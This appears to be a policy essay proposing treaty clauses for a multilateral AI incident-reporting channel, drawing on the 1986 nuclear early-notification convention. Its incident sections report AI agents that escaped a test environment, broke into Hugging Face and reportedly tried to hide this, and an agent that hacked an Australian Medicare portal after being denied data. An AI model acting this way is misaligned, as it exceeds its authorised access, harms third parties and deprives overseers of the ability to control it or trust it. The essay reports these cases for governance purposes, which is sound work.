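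The UN route is clearly the most legitimate, because every member can take part in writing the text. The Executive Council in the draft superintelligence treaty is the least legitimate, since it would make decisions with worldwide effects while most of the world had no vote. *Governing dual-use technologies* leaves open how to balance global representation against the interests of the leading AI countries. One possible compromise is to let the two leading powers settle the details of inspections on their own territory, while a wider body decides on warnings, access and help for poorer members, which affect everyone.

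Small groups are usually faster, at least at producing a text. The G7 finished its code within months, while the Council of Europe's treaty is still not in force. Chesterman notes that Maas's preferred path, in which small groups of like-minded experts settle norms that others later adopt, takes time the rest of the world may not have. The same objection applies to a quick agreement that imposes no duties. The US and Chinese governments announced their incident channel within a day of a summit, but they have yet to say what would trigger a warning.

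## How the US-China incident channel could become a multilateral agreement

The incident channel is a good case to examine because almost any state could use a warning, and sending one doesn't slow the sender's AI development. Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up the channel but haven't said what would trigger a message. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu says the real questions are whether the text defines an "incident" and "who sits at each end". Governments faced much the same questions about nuclear accidents after Chernobyl in 1986, and adopted a treaty within five months of the disaster.

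### The nuclear convention of 1986

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. On 26 September the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. They could move quickly partly because the agency had published voluntary guidelines on the subject in 1985. The treaty took effect on 27 October, thirty days after three states had consented to it (IAEA, 1986). More than 120 states have since joined.

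The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a party to give notice if an accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the release may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". This applies to accidents at private companies as well as at state facilities. The convention sets no radiation threshold, so in practice the country where the accident happens judges whether it is serious enough to report.

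That country must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the states that may be affected what happened, when it happened and, where appropriate, the exact location. It must then promptly send what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and any protective measures, and update this information as the emergency develops. The IAEA passes the first notice on to its members, the parties and any other state at risk. Each party names a contact point that is available at all hours. Recipients can use the information freely unless the sender gave it in confidence.

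Many governments joined even though the duty to warn also extends to affected states that have never joined. Countries without reactors gave up almost nothing by joining, and countries with reactors had reason to want the same promise from their neighbours.

Disagreement over whether to cover military accidents could have blocked the treaty. The drafters' list includes "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which on a plain reading covers submarine reactors, but it omits nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, states "may" report accidents outside the list, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have said they would report weapon accidents voluntarily.

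### Two incidents from 2026

Rogoff's *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine* recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models with many of their normal safeguards switched off. The models escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million AI models. According to a Reuters report cited by VOA, nearly 700 agents took part and tried to conceal what they had done. Rogoff writes that the breach went undetected for days and apparently spread to a second company.

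OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. Before then, OpenAI could not have told any government that its agents were behind the attack.

The other incident began on 18 June, when an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, the agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and opened public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

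Australia's parliament later received almost 100 pages of official messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct the delays.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Before OpenAI recorded the breach | 18 June to 12 August | Up to 55 days |
| Before OpenAI told Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Before the prime minister's office and Australia's AI safety institute knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

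OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. It then emailed Services Australia's public inbox for security tips. Staff first saw the message about a day and a half later, and they took the portal offline on 15 September after confirming the flaw. As far as the record up to 19 September shows, the Australians learned of the breach from OpenAI, not from the American government.

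### What would count as an incident

Analysts have proposed very different thresholds for the US-China channel. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave damage to people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing the hospital to close.

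Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, define an incident even more narrowly, as a distinct event in which an AI system endangers life or property and an urgent, large-scale response is necessary. The broadest scope came from the two governments' talks before the September summit. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, citing Reuters, reported that alerts might cover rogue AI anywhere in the world and any action by an autonomous system that the other side could mistake for an attack.

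| Proposed trigger | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Triolo: unauthorised access in either country | Yes, in the United States | No, because Australia is neither country |
| Chan: serious physical or economic harm | Probably not | No |
| Elmgren and Koh: danger that needs an urgent, large-scale response | Arguable | No |
| Proposal before the summit: rogue AI anywhere, or acts that look like an attack | Yes | Probably |

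None of these triggers would have led to a warning for Australia. Under the broadest one, the United States might have told China about a breach of an Australian government website without telling Australia, a US ally.

A low threshold could produce so many messages that officials stop reading them, but a high one would miss most of the incidents that have actually happened. Two levels of report would ease this problem. Elmgren and Koh want the two governments to keep the channel working through regular exchanges outside emergencies, and reports of minor incidents would give the staff something real to exchange. A draft clause could read:

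> Each party will report any event in which an AI system operated by a company, person or civilian agency under its jurisdiction enters a computer system in another state without permission, or escapes its operator's control in a way that could affect another state. A report is urgent if the event threatens life or essential services, or if the other state could mistake it for an attack.

The clause says "will", not "shall", because the September commitments are political.

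The words "operated by" put the duty to report on the state whose company ran the agent, wherever the model came from. *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that security researchers said they had detected a fleet of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map app. Tencent said the activity came from tests of other developers' models. If such agents broke into a foreign system, China would have to send the report, even if an American company had built the model.

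Elmgren and Koh propose a broader definition that would also include the theft of models by third parties and misuse by groups outside government. Both are dangerous, but a government that reported a theft would tell its rival that a valuable model was in circulation. Negotiators could leave these cases until the channel had handled some easier ones, as the drafters of the 1963 test ban left out underground explosions.

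### Military systems

The 1986 solution would also partly work for AI. Governments would have to report civilian accidents and could choose whether to report those involving their armed forces. If a company's agent accidentally entered a military network, that would still be a civilian accident, so the company's government would have to report it urgently.

Al-Sayed (2026) explains in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that this case matters so much partly because military and nuclear command systems are already entangled. It also matters because the 2022 US nuclear policy review suggests that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to some very severe non-nuclear attacks, which may include cyberattacks. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that both countries' leaders should quickly learn of any incident affecting nuclear command.

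The voluntary rule leaves a serious gap, because an agent that escaped from an army's systems would be the easiest to mistake for an attack. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a separate military hotline for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian hosts for the main channel because political disputes tend to disrupt military ones. The two ideas are compatible, and a separate military line would let other countries join the civilian channel without taking part in discussions of weapons.

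### The deadline, the alert and the recipient

"Forthwith" was enough for reactors, since operators usually notice an explosion. A deadline for AI has to state when the clock starts:

> A party will send an urgent report as soon as its government learns of the event, and any other report within 72 hours of that time.

Speed also depends on equipment and staff. Elmgren and Koh note that calls on the existing telephone link between the American and Chinese defence ministries require 48 hours' notice. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow created in 1987, are a better model because they exchange short messages in a fixed format around the clock. Al-Sayed thinks such a format could also prompt governments to consider technical and organisational questions, which might eventually lead to broader rules on AI.

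The Hiroshima Code of Conduct asks companies to work towards reporting incidents but gives no format. Elmgren and Koh suggest drawing on the OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents, which sets out standard categories for describing an incident, such as the system involved and the harm it did. The framework would help most with later analysis, since officials in the middle of an emergency need something shorter:

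> The first report will state when the event began, what kind of system it affects, whether it is continuing, whether any government ordered it, and how the recipient can recognise and stop it. The sender will add the cause and other details as it learns them.

Suppose an AI agent escaped from a French company's test and entered a hospital network in Kenya. In its first message, France could give the time of the intrusion, the network's address and the connection to block, and state that nobody had ordered the intrusion. Kenya would not need to know the model's name, the data centre's location or how the agent escaped.

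Anyone sending such a message also needs to know where to send it, which OpenAI apparently did not when it wrote to Services Australia:

> The report will go to every state that the event affects or may affect, whether or not that state is a party. Each party will name a contact point that is staffed at all hours and can reach its technical experts and senior officials.

Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department for the American end of the channel, supported by the American AI safety institute, which already deals with the leading developers. They suggest the Foreign Ministry and the internet regulator for the Chinese end. Other countries could pair a diplomatic office with a technical one in the same way.

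A commitment to warn states outside the agreement would already have helped Australia. The United States and China could promise each other to warn every country, without consulting anyone else and before a third country joined.

### Secrets, and what the recipient may do

An alert can expose both sides. It tells the recipient that the sender's company has lost control of a system, and it may tell other readers that the victim has an unrepaired flaw. The IAEA can send a nuclear notice to everyone at once because publicity doesn't make fallout worse. A software flaw becomes more dangerous as more people learn of it, so an AI agreement should depart from the 1986 model here:

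> Only affected states will receive technical details until they have had time to repair the flaw. Recipients may use a report to protect their own systems and warn people at risk. They will not use it to develop AI systems or justify trade restrictions.

In September, Australian officials worried that OpenAI might go public before the government was ready, because the company had announced that it would soon disclose other incidents. The security chief at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the Medicare breach unless both sides agreed.

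The limit on how recipients use a report would be almost impossible to enforce. If an alert revealed where a Chinese company rented its chips, Washington could cut off access and claim to have found out some other way. Leaving such facts out is better protection, and the 1986 drafters allowed this by asking for an exact location only "where appropriate". Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

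Al-Sayed warns that a channel between states can hide failures that are the developer's responsibility, and too much secrecy would increase that risk. The parties could reduce it by publishing a short account of each incident, including the company's name, after the affected state has made its repairs.

### What a government has not been told

In the US-Russian nuclear system, each government reports on its own forces and weapons. Al-Sayed argues that such a system is "pointless" for AI unless states also regulate their companies, because private developers hold the information. Some of the hacking incidents of 2026 became known only because companies reported themselves.

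A few laws already require AI developers to report incidents. California's frontier AI law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

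These laws probably would not have produced a warning about the Medicare portal. California's definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and the EU's mainly covers serious harm to people, property, infrastructure or fundamental rights. An incident in which an agent opened some internal files would be unlikely to qualify. Even if it did, none of the three laws requires the office that receives a report to tell a government on the other side of the world.

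The White House accord of September 2026 does not fill the gap either. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the steps that six companies discussed with the administration on 3 December, including hiring outside auditors and adding controls so that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The steps do not include telling the government when the controls fail.

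A multilateral agreement would therefore need a clause about domestic law:

> Each party will require companies under its jurisdiction to keep records of what their AI systems do, check them regularly, and report any event covered by this agreement to the government within 72 hours of discovering it.

With this clause and the others in force, OpenAI would have told Washington about the Medicare breach by 15 August. If Washington had passed the news to a staffed contact point that day, the Australian officials who learned of the breach on 19 September would have known 35 days earlier. Only more frequent checks of the records could have shortened the time before OpenAI recorded the breach, which is why the clause requires such checks.

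The draft would have helped Hugging Face less. The attack ended a week before OpenAI identified its agents, so a report on 20 July could not have stopped it. Governments whose citizens used the site might still have wanted to know that a failed test was responsible, particularly if they had begun to suspect another state.

Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major companies to report serious incidents. Elmgren and Koh agree that these systems are underdeveloped but think waiting for them would take too long. They are right that officials can agree on a form and test the line in the meantime. But an American official who hears nothing from Beijing might conclude that nothing has happened, when Beijing may not know whether there has been an incident.

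### Will states report?

Governments may also know about an incident and not disclose it. Chinese AI companies are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", Chan told AFP in the Khaleej Times report, and their government might share that fear. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* says Beijing is hesitant to offer the transparency that arms control requires and may see proposed deals as a covert way to contain China.

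The nuclear convention works partly because accidents tend to be hard to hide. Sweden detected the fallout from Chernobyl, and any government that hid a similar accident today would expect its neighbours to find out. Victims of AI incidents sometimes notice an intrusion too, as Hugging Face did, but Services Australia apparently noticed nothing for twelve weeks. So states will probably under-report AI incidents more than nuclear ones.

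Governments have the least reason to stay silent about the most serious incidents. A government whose company had disabled a rival's power grid would want to warn the rival to avoid retaliation. If a breach is minor and nobody has noticed it, there is no such risk, and the government could easily decide to say nothing. Domestic reporting laws make these breaches harder to keep secret, because several officials know about a breach once a company has reported it.

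The parties could also make honest reporting easier by agreeing that a report is not an admission of legal fault. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) proposes a standing dialogue to review incidents after they happen, modelled partly on the US-China maritime consultations that began in 1998. If a company or researcher later revealed something that a government had not reported, the other side could raise it in the dialogue without accusing anyone in public.

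### From two parties to many

Elmgren and Koh want the channel to start with two countries, because a small number of parties keeps coordination simple, but also to leave room for more to take part later. The two governments could write that into the text at the start:

> Any state may join by naming a contact point and accepting these commitments.

Without such a clause, Washington or Beijing could veto each newcomer. The United States might want to keep that veto, even though the draft doesn't create the kind of global regulator Washington opposes. Countries with advanced AI developers, such as Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, would be the most useful early members because they would have incidents to report. The 1986 convention is also open to regional organisations, and a similar rule would let the EU join and pass on the incident reports its AI Office receives.

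Washington and Beijing would benefit from including other countries, because an escaped agent could be running on rented computers in a third country, where neither has the power to switch it off. In 1986, governments adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents on the same day, one on notification and one on assistance. AI negotiators could likewise write a second agreement asking members to help stop a dangerous system on their territory. Keeping it separate would prevent a dispute about foreign requests to shut down a data centre from delaying the warnings.

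AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, which had both superpowers as members when Chernobyl exploded. China belongs to neither the OECD nor the network of AI safety institutes, the United States is not in WAICO, and the Trump administration opposes a governing role for the UN. However, the 1986 nuclear accident convention lets states notify one another directly as well as through the IAEA. An AI agreement could begin with direct notification, using a list of contact points maintained by any government acceptable to both the United States and China.

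Adding members could also make the US-China channel more reliable. Elmgren and Koh note that China did not answer calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline after American forces bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a collision between military aircraft near Hainan in 2001. If China stopped answering during an AI incident, the United States could at least ask another member to deliver the warning.
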